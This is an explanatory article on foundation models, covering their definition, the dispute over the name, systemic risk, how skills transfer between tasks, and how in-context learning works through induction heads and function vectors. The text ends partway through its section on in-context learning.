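# Foundation models: how skills and flaws transfer across tasks, and how wide use changes systemic risk

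## What foundation models are and how they differ from task-specific systems

A foundation model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that a developer trains once on broad data and that people then adapt to many tasks. The best-known kind is the large language model, which works with text and is used in chatbots such as ChatGPT. Other foundation models work with images, sound, proteins or the movements of robots. Older AI products mostly relied on task-specific systems. A system built to filter spam, for example, could not be used to rate borrowers.

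The term "foundation model" comes from a group of more than a hundred researchers at Stanford University. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) defines it as any model "trained on broad data (generally using self-supervision at scale)" that people can adapt to a wide range of further tasks. Self-supervision means that the training data supplies the answers, as when the training program hides a word of a sentence and the model predicts it.

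### One job done two ways

Sorting customer complaints is a convenient job for a comparison because companies have automated it by almost every method available. In 2018 the ride-hailing company Uber received hundreds of thousands of support messages a day. For each one, its staff had to pick among thousands of categories, such as a cancelled trip or the wrong food, and then choose a reply. *COTA* (Molino, Zheng and Wang, 2018) describes the system the company built to help them.

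For the first version, engineers reduced the words in each message to their basic forms, counted them and compressed the counts into about 200 numbers that represented topics. They measured how similar each new message was to old messages in each category, and added facts they expected to matter, such as the city and whether the sender was a driver or a passenger. A general learning algorithm then worked from these inputs. The second version used a neural network that learned useful patterns directly from the raw text. Staff saw the three most likely categories, and in a live trial the system cut the time to resolve a complaint by 10 percent without reducing customer satisfaction.

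All of that work was for one company's complaints. A system of this kind can fail when the subject changes even slightly. *Transforming the Voice of the Customer* (2025) describes classifiers that judged statements about the needs of wood stain buyers, and warns that the classifiers might not agree with professional judges about other products.

A company that starts today can take a model someone else has trained and either fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on the company's own examples, or prompt it, which means writing an instruction. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) tests both approaches, along with an older method, on IT help desk requests that fall into eight categories.

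| Method | Labelled requests supplied | Correct on the same 1,000 test requests |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts with logistic regression | 33,486 | 84.7% |
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 33,486 | 87.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted | 24 | 47.7% |

Gupta groups DistilBERT with the conventional classifiers, but it is a smaller model derived from BERT, the Google language model that the Stanford group names among its first examples. So an adapted foundation model did best here, beating the method based on word counts by about three points. The prompted model did badly, though it beat the roughly 28 percent that always choosing the largest category would score. Gupta warns against reading this as a test of ability. The prompt named the categories without defining them, and a name such as "Miscellaneous" does not show what a particular help desk puts in that category. The four prompted models tested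 were also small and cheap.

The choice between fine-tuning a model and prompting one seems to depend on how much labelled data a company has. *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots* (2026) cites a finding by Pecher and colleagues that fine-tuned models need about 100 labelled examples on average to match prompted ones, and can need thousands to beat them on yes-or-no questions. A new firm without a large archive of sorted messages like Uber's can still prompt a model right away.

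Foundation models also change where the labour goes. Uber's engineers spent their effort on features and network design, whereas Gupta's fine-tuning took two passes through the data on a single graphics chip, and prompting took no training. The company still has to define its categories, choose examples and check the results. The trained model, which is the expensive part, also serves other customers, and may sort complaints for one firm and summarise contracts for another.

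These systems also differ in how much control a company has over them. Uber controlled every part of its system, from the messages to the screen where staff saw the suggestions. A company that prompts someone else's model controls the prompt, the examples and the surrounding software, while the provider chooses the training data and can replace the model. Gupta recorded the date of the test, 22 May 2026, partly because the name "gpt-4o-mini" refers to whichever version OpenAI serves at the time. A company that fine-tunes a downloadable model has more control because nobody else can alter its copy, though it had no say in the original training.

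### How the model works

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. After "The parcel arrived two weeks", a good model gives "late" a high probability. Training compares the model's prediction with the token that came next. The penalty is usually −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. It is 0.69 if p is one half and 4.6 if p is one in a hundred. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly each part of the network affects the next, to lower the penalty. GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model that the Stanford group discusses most often, has 175 billion weights.

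The training text needs no labels because it already contains the answers, so training can use a large part of the internet. The same weights have to work for complaints, recipes, court rulings and program code, which is probably the basic reason that anything a model learns this way transfers from one task to another.

Most leading models are transformers, a type of network that dates from 2017. At each position in the text a transformer keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer of the network adds to that list twice. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, slightly simplified:

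h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the stream before the layer, Attn is the layer's attention heads, and MLP is a multi-layer perceptron, a small network of an older kind.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query, a key and a value, each a shorter list of numbers, from the stream at each position. It compares the current position's query with the key at each position it can draw on by taking their dot product and dividing by √d, where d is the length of the lists. The softmax function turns the results into proportions that add up to 1. The head then mixes the values in those proportions, multiplies the mixture by another set of weights and adds the result to the stream.

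The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a table of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function, multiplies again and adds the result to the stream. The division of labour is not perfectly clean, but Barez and colleagues write that MLP layers often transform features and retrieve facts. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example "A scared, winged creature". Attention heads can bring information about "scared" and "winged" to the position of "creature", where the MLP layers can combine it and make a verb such as "fluttered" more probable. Neither component is specific to animals or to complaints.

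Pretraining is the first, long stage of training, which covers the whole broad dataset. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by over a hundred independent experts, says that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Pretraining produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but not yet very useful as an assistant. If a user asks it a question, it may well continue with more questions.

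Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, more specific set of examples, which changes the model's weights. Prompting adapts the model without changing them. The user writes an instruction, perhaps with a few solved examples, and the model continues from that text. Researchers call the ability to take up a new task this way in-context learning.

Developers use post-training to shape a pretrained model's behaviour. It includes fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it produces answers and is adjusted to favour those that score well. The scores may come from human judgements or, in mathematics and programming, from automatic checks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier gains came largely from bigger pretraining runs, while recent ones have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation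 at the time of use.

A company that adapts a finished commercial model therefore builds on its post-training as well, which can cause problems. In one of Gupta's results, a small Llama model lost 12.3 percentage points when the prompt included examples, because its output often began with a statement that it would classify the request and reached the 64-token limit before giving an answer. The model presumably picked up this chatbot habit in post-training.

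### What emerged and what became shared

Bommasani and colleagues divide the recent history of AI into three stages, and Uber's two versions illustrate the first two. With machine learning, from the 1990s, programmers stopped writing out how to solve a task and let an algorithm infer the method from examples. The same algorithm could be used for many tasks, as logistic regression can in both banks and hospitals. People still had to design the features, as Uber's engineers did for their first version.

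From about 2010, deep learning replaced hand-designed features with features learned in training, and many applications could share one network architecture. Uber's second version roughly fits this pattern, although its engineers still shaped part of the network around the company's own tree of complaint categories. They also planned to release the general architecture as a free toolbox.

In the third stage, which the Stanford group dates from the end of 2018, whole abilities emerged from training, and different systems began to share the trained model itself. The group's main example of an emergent ability is in-context learning in GPT-3, which nobody had specifically trained for or expected. Before 2019, pretraining on raw text was one subfield of language research. By 2021, almost all of the best language systems were adapted from a handful of models such as BERT.

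The group calls the two trends emergence and homogenization. Emergence here means that behaviour is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed", so it results from training and no programmer wrote it. A skill can emerge in this sense while improving quite smoothly with model size. Many later writers instead use the word for an ability that is absent in small models and appears, sometimes abruptly, in large ones. *Foundation models in brief* (Schneider, 2022) already comes close to this usage when it calls in-context learning emergent and adds that smaller models had not shown it. The Stanford report contributed to the confusion by also describing in-context learning as a surprise that resulted from scale.

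Homogenization means that many applications come to rely on the same methods and eventually on the same model. An improvement to that model can help every product that uses it, and a defect can spread just as widely. "On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" is not entirely clear about whether defects always spread. Its abstract states that all adapted models inherit the foundation model's defects. The body says that systems "might" inherit the same biases, and allows that a model capable of toxic output could be tolerable if the application around it includes precautions. The weaker claim is easier to defend because a filter or a round of fine-tuning can remove a flaw in one product, though each company has to know about the flaw and fix it.

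### The dispute over the name

The Stanford group wanted a word for the role these models play. "Language model" was too narrow, since the approach already extended to images and proteins. "Pretrained model" described a technique but not the change in how people build AI. The group also considered "general-purpose model", which doesn't convey that the model is unfinished and needs adapting. In *Reflections on Foundation Models* (2021), a reply to critics published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang wrote that the candidates had also included "inframodel" and "pluripotent model", and that the centre held a tournament to choose. They preferred "foundation" to "foundational" because a foundation can be shaky, as they thought the existing ones were.

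Critics still saw the name as a boast. In *Has AI found a new Foundation?*, Marcus and Davis (2021) argued that builders must be able to rely on a foundation, as programmers rely on an operating system to store files, and that these models were not reliable in that way. In their best-known example, a thirsty person pours a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink it and die. Marcus and Davis added that the models were bad at arithmetic and had no natural way to use a database, so they could not even convert rupees into Danish kroner. They also quoted the computer scientist Mark Riedl, who called the name a brilliant "PR stunt".

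In *Response on "Foundation Models"*, the computer vision researcher Jitendra Malik (2021) objected to treating language models as a template for all AI research. He liked training a large generic model and then fine-tuning it, which his own group had done for object detection in 2014. But he argued that intelligence grows out of perceiving and acting in a physical world, and that models without that grounding are "castles in the air", though useful ones. Bommasani and Liang replied that foundation models can have such grounding and that some had already learned from images and video. They also denied claiming that the models were the foundation of AI as a whole.

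Five years later, the complaint about arithmetic is obsolete. In 2025, AI systems solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level, and current products can search the web, query databases and run other software. Much of the progress has come from reinforcement learning and tools added to the pretrained model. That partly supports Marcus and Davis, who wrote that the models would fall short "on their own", but the Stanford definition always assumed that others would build on them.

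Their complaint about reliability has held up better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence up to December 2025, still lists false statements and simple errors that derail longer projects among the weaknesses of leading systems. The mathematical results came from models without bodies, which counts against the strong form of Malik's argument. But the same survey found that AI could not yet run a robot well enough to do basic housework, so the argument still has some force for physical tasks. The name "foundation model" seems a fair description of what companies do with these models, but it is not evidence that the models are sound.

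### Two neighbouring terms

EU law and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* use the term "general-purpose AI" instead, and for most purposes a general-purpose AI model and a foundation model are the same thing. The terms differ slightly in emphasis, since "foundation" stresses that others build on the model and "general-purpose" stresses that it can do many jobs, with or without further work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers both cases by referring to systems that can perform a wide range of tasks or that people can adapt to perform them. A model is one part of a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access.

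Systemic risk is risk to a whole system, such as a market or a sector, rather than only to one user of a product. If every shop in a town takes card payments through the same company, one fault at that company can stop trade across the town. If the shops used several companies, a fault at one would stop trade at only some of them. Official documents also use the term in other ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies it to harms that arise as AI changes behaviour, organisations and society, such as disruption of the labour market, while EU law links it to the most capable general-purpose models.

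## How simple operations and rules of thumb carry over between tasks

Transfer is the effect, good or bad, that training on one task has on performance on another. It is easiest to study in the simple operations that a network uses in many tasks, such as copying a word from earlier in the text, matching opening and closing brackets, or adding two digits.

In a transformer, a simple operation or rule of thumb is a pattern in the weights. For example, an attention head that copies picks out one earlier position and makes the token there a more probable output. The head works on lists of numbers, so it can copy a surname in a contract or a variable name in a program, as long as the earlier layers represent both in a form its weights can use. Otherwise, the head won't help with the new task and may interfere with it.

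Computer vision relied on this sort of reuse before language models did. Networks trained on photographs tend to develop edge detectors in their first layers, and X-ray images contain edges too. Engineers could therefore fine-tune such a network on a small set of their own images, much as Malik's group did for object detection. Reuse is harder to demonstrate in language. A model that finds the right clause in a new contract may have a general ability to look things up, or its training data may have included thousands of similar contracts.

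### Practice on data without meaning

One way to separate the two explanations is to train a model first on data that contain no facts. Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, did this with sequences that short computer programs generate by fixed rules, such as copying a list, reversing it, sorting it or removing its duplicates. They then trained the same network on a different task or on ordinary text, leaving every weight free to change. One of the rules produces balanced brackets:

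( [ { } ] )

The network learns by predicting the next symbol. After the first four symbols, the next one can either open another bracket or close the square bracket, which is the latest one still open. The last symbol closes the round bracket that began the sequence, so to predict it the network has to skip the six symbols in between, which are already matched.

The recall task looks quite different. It lists 30 pairs, each made of a marker and a value, and then repeats one of the markers. The network has to output the value that went with it:

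m1 52, m2 17, m3 88, … , m30 64, m2 → 17

Jiang and colleagues used tiny two-layer networks and averaged the results over ten runs. The networks answered about 10 percent of the recall questions correctly without any first stage, and 98 percent after practice on brackets. Recall fell to about 10 percent when the symbols within each practice sequence were shuffled, which keeps the same brackets but destroys the matching. Scrambling the trained weights within each layer also removed the gain, so the improvement did not come merely from starting with weights of a better size.

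Practice on nested brackets may help with recall because both tasks require the network to look back past a lot of irrelevant material to one earlier symbol. Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, a shorter early version of the work, suggest that matching nested brackets gives the network an ability to recall. But nobody has traced the operation through the weights, and one result is hard to reconcile with any simple explanation. Practice on brackets that may cross, as in ( [ ) ], left recall at between 7 and 19 percent, and Shinnick and colleagues list the reason as an open question. One possible reason is that crossing brackets require only a running count of how many of each kind are open, so the network never has to find a particular one.

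Practice that helped with one task could also be a bad starting point for another. Practice on sequences of four kinds of bracket, which had produced the 98 percent result, cut the score on adding numbers written backwards from 76 to 36 percent. Practice at copying lists cut the score on sorting from 83 to 20 percent. Backwards addition did best, at 91 percent, after practice on a cellular automaton, a row of cells that switch on and off according to the state of their neighbours.

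### Moving only part of the network

To find out which layers hold what helps with recall, Jiang and colleagues copied either the attention layers or the MLP layers from the practised network into a new one. They set the remaining weights randomly and trained the whole network on recall as before. The table shows the percentage of recall questions each new network then answered correctly. A network with no practice scored 11 percent.

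| First-stage practice | All layers kept | Attention layers only | MLP layers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested brackets (four kinds) | 98.3 | 11.6 | 8.7 |
| Copying a list | 18.8 | 99.0 | 7.0 |
| Reversing a list | 33.3 | 98.6 | 7.3 |
| Adding to and removing from a stack | 55.2 | 98.9 | 7.1 |
| Cellular automaton | 10.5 | 11.6 | 8.7 |

After training on copying, keeping only the attention layers worked far better than keeping the whole network. Presumably the attention layers had learned a general way of looking back at earlier input, while the MLP layers had learned something useful only for copying. Later training has to undo what the MLP layers learned before it can make progress, and starting them from random weights avoids this. In the stack row, results with all layers kept varied enormously between runs, which suggests that some networks recovered from the bad start and others did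 not.

Brackets gave the opposite result, since the attention layers and the MLP layers were each useless without the other. The two may have learned to work together, with the attention layers relying on what the MLP layers add to the residual stream. But keeping the complete network can also preserve the numbers that encode each token's position, which neither partial test keeps, so the comparison can't show whether the layers learned to work together.

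Which layers are most useful to keep also depends on the later task. Keeping the attention layers worked better for pure Java code, while keeping the MLP layers worked better for plain English. The MLP result is odd because these layers often retrieve facts, and the initial training data contained none. The team also combined the attention layers of a model trained to remove duplicates with the MLP layers of a model trained on the cellular automaton. After further training, the combined network averaged 89 percent over four tasks, compared with 57 percent for a network without the initial training.

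### From toy tasks to ordinary text

For ordinary text, Jiang and colleagues trained larger models, with about 124 million weights, to sort lists, merge them and remove duplicates. With about two million tokens of this practice, or 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the real data, the models did better than those given standard pretraining on web text, program code and written mathematics. In a second comparison, the practised models needed 55 percent of the web text, 67 percent of the code and 86 percent of the mathematics to reach the same loss (the average penalty for wrong predictions) as the standard models.

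The saving was smaller in a model about ten times the size, with 1.3 billion weights, which needed 66 percent of the web text and 75 percent of the code. Lower loss also did not always make the model much better at tasks. On HellaSwag, a test of picking the most sensible of four endings to a short passage, practice raised the score from 27.6 to 28.3 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

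In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) tested the method on models with up to 7 billion weights, and trained a 3-billion-weight model on up to 100 billion tokens of text. For practice, they mostly used bracket sequences in which pairs may cross. Practice raised the average score over ten benchmarks by 1.3 points in the 3-billion-weight model and by 0.6 points in the largest. On one mixture of text, the 3-billion-weight model scored slightly higher after 63 billion tokens than one trained without practice did after 84 billion. The gains are modest, but practice added only about 1 percent to the computation.

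Yamaguchi and colleagues found little sign that brackets teach a network something like grammar, as earlier researchers had thought because sentences also nest inside one another. Across 12 combinations of model size and text, only one showed a steady improvement at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. All 12 improved on a test that required the model to repeat a list of nouns from earlier in the text. They conclude that training on brackets helps models retrieve things over long distances. This supports the recall explanation, although the earlier finding that crossing brackets did not help recall in the tiny networks fits it less well.

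They also tried removing duplicates, one of the exercises that had worked for Jiang and colleagues, and it cut the benchmark average by 7.2 points. They attribute the drop to the fact that this exercise requires only tracking which tokens have appeared, not finding a particular position. The amount of training may also matter. They trained their models on roughly a billion tokens, several hundred times as many as Jiang's needed, and Jiang and colleagues had already found that too much training on removing duplicates makes later results worse.

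Other researchers have looked for better data for this first stage. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) reports that automaton data worked better than web text. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) used formal derivations, in which each line follows from earlier ones by a rule of logic. A program worked backwards from a conclusion, using 247 patterns of inference, to find premises that would support it. One pattern has the premises "if G then Q", "if F then P" and "G or F", and the conclusion "Q or P". The model received the premises, the steps so far and the goal, and had to produce the next step.

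Before training the model on English, the team removed the parts tied to the logical symbols and kept the layers in between. After about 100 billion tokens of educational web text, the model averaged 87.4 percent on 17 elementary language tasks, such as changing the form of a word. A model with no earlier training averaged 77.3 percent. One first trained on brackets averaged 80.3 percent, and one first trained on sorting, merging and removing duplicates averaged 76.8 percent. The model first trained on logic reached 80 percent with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than the model with no earlier training.

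Logical derivations may have helped more than brackets because they make the network keep track of which symbol stands for what over many lines. The evidence is limited. The model had only 254 million weights, and the researchers had the budget for only one full run of each kind. They also kept only those tasks on which at least one of the practised models reached 80 percent, which could favour practice. All four models ended up almost equally good at predicting text. Even 100 billion tokens is far less than the tens of trillions on which developers often train commercial models, so it is unclear how much any of this practice would help those models.

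### Arithmetic from many partial rules

Procedural practice deliberately teaches a network a particular operation, whereas the operations a network develops in ordinary pretraining may differ from textbook methods. Arithmetic is a good area in which to study this because the correct method is well known.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B, which has 8 billion weights. They focused on individual neurons, the thousands of units in the middle of each MLP layer. Each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers to the stream, scaled by how strongly the input activates it. The researchers ran the model on a problem such as 226 − 68, replaced one neuron's activation with its value from an unrelated problem such as 21 + 17, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent,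 accounted for most of the model's arithmetic.

Most of these neurons follow a heuristic, a rule of thumb that often points to the right answer without a full method. One neuron responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180 and makes all the numbers in that range more probable. Others respond to a remainder, for instance when a number is even, or to a pattern of digits. The rules can identify the answer together, though none does so alone. In the table below, the range comes from the study, while the other two rules and the equal scores are simplified for illustration.

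| Possible answer to 226 − 68 | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Between 140 and 165 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 157 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The correct answer, 158, scores one point higher than any other number. If the last-digit rule fails to respond to this problem, 158 ties with the 15 other numbers from 150 to 165, and the model will often be wrong by a small amount. If the narrower range rule fails, 158 ties with 168 and 178, and the model will often be wrong by 10 or 20.

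Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and place it somewhere between a real algorithm and a memorised table of answers. They matched 91 percent of the important neurons to a rule that a person would recognise. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy mainly on the problems where that rule applied. The effect was only partial, as expected if several rules support each answer. More rules applied, on average, to the problems the model got wrong, so its errors did not come from a shortage of rules. Together, though, those rules supported the correct answer slightly less strongly.

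The rules are partly shared between operations. About 45 percent of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it, so more than half were also important for at least one other. But the study used only numbers that the model handles as single tokens, which for Llama3-8B means up to 1,000. A rule about answers between 150 and 180 does not apply to ten-digit numbers, and the researchers warn that models that handle each digit separately may work differently.

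### The same neurons in word problems and calendars

Later studies tested whether these neurons also work outside bare calculations. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave Llama models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. Llama-3-8B got 75 percent of multiplications right in symbols, 97 percent in code and 65 percent in words. Despite these differences, the team found a core of neurons used for all three formats. Switching off this core damaged the arithmetic far more than switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

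They also copied the shared neurons' activations from a format in which the model had succeeded into one where it had failed on the same numbers. This corrected more than 97 percent of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85 percent in multiplication. These corrections are weaker evidence of a shared skill than they appear, because activations from a successful run may already contain the answer. Only 31 percent of the neurons fell into exactly the same class of rule in all three formats. Still, the model can apparently use a skill that works well in code to solve word problems too, provided that its earlier layers supply the right input.

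In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, although it represents the months in a circle and could in principle find the answer by moving round it. When the researchers moved the relevant part of the model's internal state from this question into an ordinary sum, the model tended to output 14, and when they moved the state from 6 + 8 into a question about months, it tended to output February. The same 28 neurons in one layer do the adding for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers.

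For steps of up to one full cycle, the model answered 82 percent of the month questions correctly. Most of its errors on these cyclic questions came where the answer had to pass the end of the cycle, as with two months after December. Even when it answered a month question wrongly, such as twenty months after October, the researchers could often recover the correct sum, in this case 30. So the addition had carried over well, and the model went wrong when converting the sum back to a month, a step that plain addition never requires.

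Feucht and colleagues describe the adding neurons in terms of repeating waves. One group tracks whether the sum is odd or even, another tracks its remainder when divided by five, and another tracks its last digit. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds similar waves in the number representations of different language models, and notes that computer vision has long used features of this type to detect edges. *Close enough?* (2026) describes work in which separate circuits handle units, tens and hundreds, even when the model reads the whole number as one token. Some of these accounts may describe the same thing, since a neuron that follows a last-digit rule will also trace a wave that repeats every ten.

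Longer sums bring in carrying. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, had Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, add three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates the pressure from the columns to the right as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down to a whole carry. If r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on, then

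Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + …

and the carry is the whole-number part of Φ. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11. For the hundreds column Φ is therefore 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, so the answer begins with a 6, and it is indeed 651. An estimate of 1.4 or 1.6 would have given the same carry. In 133 + 233 + 333, however, Φ for the hundreds column is 0.99. An estimate only slightly too high produces a carry of 1, and the answer becomes 799 instead of 699. This would explain why the model's errors are so often off by one in a single digit.

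It is not known whether leading models calculate in the same way. Nikankin and colleagues found similar rules in Llama3-70B, the largest model they tested, but the newer studies of Llama and Qwen tested no models above 8 billion weights. Naganna and colleagues cite a study by Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who found that an Anthropic model uses one path for the rough size of a number and another for its exact value. This resembles the combination of range and last-digit rules. All these findings concern answers that a model gives without writing out the steps. A model that writes them out or runs a calculator program can get long sums right even if its quick rules are poor.

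### Which documents help a model reason

A different approach is to start from the training data. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated which documents had contributed to particular answers by two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights. The exact way to measure a document's contribution is to retrain the model without it, which is out of the question for millions of documents. They used an approximation called an influence function:

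influence of document x ≈ −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(x)

f is the log-probability that the model gives to its answer, and L(x) is the training penalty on document x. The gradient ∇L(x) is the direction in which the document pushes the weights, H⁻¹ adjusts that push for the curvature of the overall training penalty, and ∇f converts the change in the weights into a change in f. The team scored 5 million documents, or 2.5 billion tokens, against 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions for each model. The factual questions included the height of the tallest mountain. The reasoning questions included short calculations such as (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line through two points, and solving simple equations.

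The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55 percent of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30 percent with the larger. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4 percent and zero. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, sampled documents outside the top 500 contained the result of a step, such as 7 − 4 = 3, so the low figures for reasoning were not simply due to answers missing from the sample.

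Material that showed a method did rank highly for reasoning. Code or formulas for calculating a slope appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers. Control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning mostly lacked this pattern. The models seem to have learned a procedure from many examples and applied it to new numbers, but to have depended more for facts on particular documents that stated them.

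Ruis and colleagues sampled only a small part of the pretraining data, and they acknowledge another possible explanation, that a few rare documents outside the sample contain the answers and matter more than any they scored. They think this is unlikely for such simple sums, which is reasonable, but they cannot rule it out. Their method also leaves out the attention layers and the later fine-tuning.

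The study found reuse mostly within one kind of problem. Documents that helped with slopes did not generally help with equations. Program code is the best candidate for material that helps across different kinds of problems, because it was over-represented among the most influential documents for all the reasoning tasks. Pages from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites with a large section on programming, appeared among these documents about ten times as often as chance would predict. Code was also over-represented among the documents that made the correct reasoning less probable, and the study does not establish how the helpful code differs from the harmful code.

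## How a model learns a new task from examples in its prompt

Copying a word or adding two digits helps a model only when the task calls for it, and a prompt does not always name the task. It may contain only this:

France: Paris; Japan: Tokyo; Kenya: Nairobi; Peru:

If a prompt lists several countries with their capitals and ends with "Peru", a good model continues with "Lima", even though the prompt contains no instruction to name capitals. If the examples had paired each country with its currency, the same model would have produced "sol", with no change to its weights.

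A model that infers a task from examples in its prompt is doing in-context learning. Researchers call a prompt with a few solved examples "few-shot" and one with none "zero-shot". In-context learning is a meta-level technique, meaning a way of tackling tasks in general. A model can use it for tasks involving capitals, currencies or customer complaints, whereas adding digits helps only with sums.

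In-context learning became widely known through "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-3. According to *Nested Learning* (2025), that paper defined it as using knowledge from pretraining to infer and perform a new task from the context alone. The definition doesn't specify how much the task can differ from what the model learned in pretraining, and researchers have argued about that ever since.

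### Copying what came next

The first mechanism that researchers proposed is a pair of attention heads in different layers. Suppose a text runs A B C A B, where each letter stands for a token. C is a good guess for the next token because it followed B last time. Barez and colleagues use this sequence to explain how the pair works:

1. A head in an earlier layer passes information about each token to the position after it. The residual stream at C now records that the token before it was B.
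2. At the second B, a head in a later layer forms a query that matches this record, so it attends to C.
3. The later head copies C into the stream at the current position, which makes C more probable as the next token.

The later head is called an induction head. For example, if "Dr Okafor" appears on the first page of a report, the pair can supply "Okafor" after "Dr" on the fifth page, even if the name was never in the training data.

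To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, gave models a sequence of 50 random tokens, r₁ to r₅₀, followed by the same 50 again, r′₁ to r′₅₀. Random tokens leave a model nothing to go on except the repetition. The induction score of a head a is

S_ind(a) = Σ a(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁)

Here a(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁) is the head's attention from a token in the second copy to the token that followed its match in the first copy. The sum runs over the whole second copy. Yin and Steinhardt divided the sum by the head's total attention and averaged the result over 1,000 sequences, so a head that attended only to these following tokens would score 1.

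An induction head alone cannot complete the list of capitals. At the last colon, it would attend to the tokens that followed the earlier colons: Paris, Tokyo and Nairobi. Copying them might make city names in general more probable, but the head cannot copy "Lima" because it does not appear in the prompt.

### A compact code for the task

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for a part of the model's internal state that represents the task itself. They ran many few-shot prompts for one task and averaged each head's output at the last token. Then they spoiled the prompts by shuffling the answers, as in "France: Nairobi; Japan: Paris", so that the examples no longer showed any consistent relation. On a spoiled prompt they replaced one head's output with its average from the good prompts and measured how far the right answer recovered. This gives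 the function vector score:

S_FV(a) = f(p̃ | a := ā)[y] − f(p̃)[y]

p̃ is the spoiled prompt, y is the right answer, f(p̃)[y] is the probability that the model gives to y, and ā is the head's average output on good prompts. A head scores highly if its usual output for the task is enough to bring back much of the right answer.

Few heads do this, and for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, the team kept ten out of 448. They added up the average outputs of these heads to get a single list of numbers, called the function vector for the task. They could then give the model a prompt with no examples, such as "Peru:", and add the vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the layers.

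Across six tasks, including capitals, opposites and translation into French, adding the vector raised the accuracy of Llama 2 70B from 8.2 to 83.8 percent and that of GPT-J from 5.5 to 57.5 percent. These figures cover only questions the model could answer when given ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. The vector for opposites also worked in the middle of ordinary sentences. When the prompt was "When I think of the word [X], it usually means", GPT-J produced the opposite of X 0.3 percent of the time without the vector and 67.7 percent with it.

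Adding the vector in the last layers had little effect. The vector seems to trigger work in later layers, such as retrieving the name of Peru's capital.

A later study shows how the vector forms from the separate examples. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, blocked a model's attention so that the last token could draw on only one example at a time. They recorded the vector v₁, v₂ and so on that each example produced alone, and found that the vector for the full prompt was close to a weighted sum:

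v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

With ordinary prompts, the attention heads mostly gave more weight to later examples. Other prompts included ambiguous examples, such as "Luxembourg: Luxembourg", which could illustrate either naming the capital or repeating the word. With these prompts, the heads instead gave more weight to examples that fitted only one task, and this preference was stronger when information could pass between the examples. Most of this evidence comes from Gemma 2 2B, a small model.

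### Which heads the ability depends on

Yin and Steinhardt studied which mechanism few-shot performance depends on, using 12 open models with 70 million to 7 billion weights (seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B). In each model, they ranked the heads by induction score and by function vector score, then took the top 2 percent of each ranking. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15 percent in the rest. The scores were still related, because in most models a typical function vector head had a higher induction score than about 90 to 95 percent of all heads.

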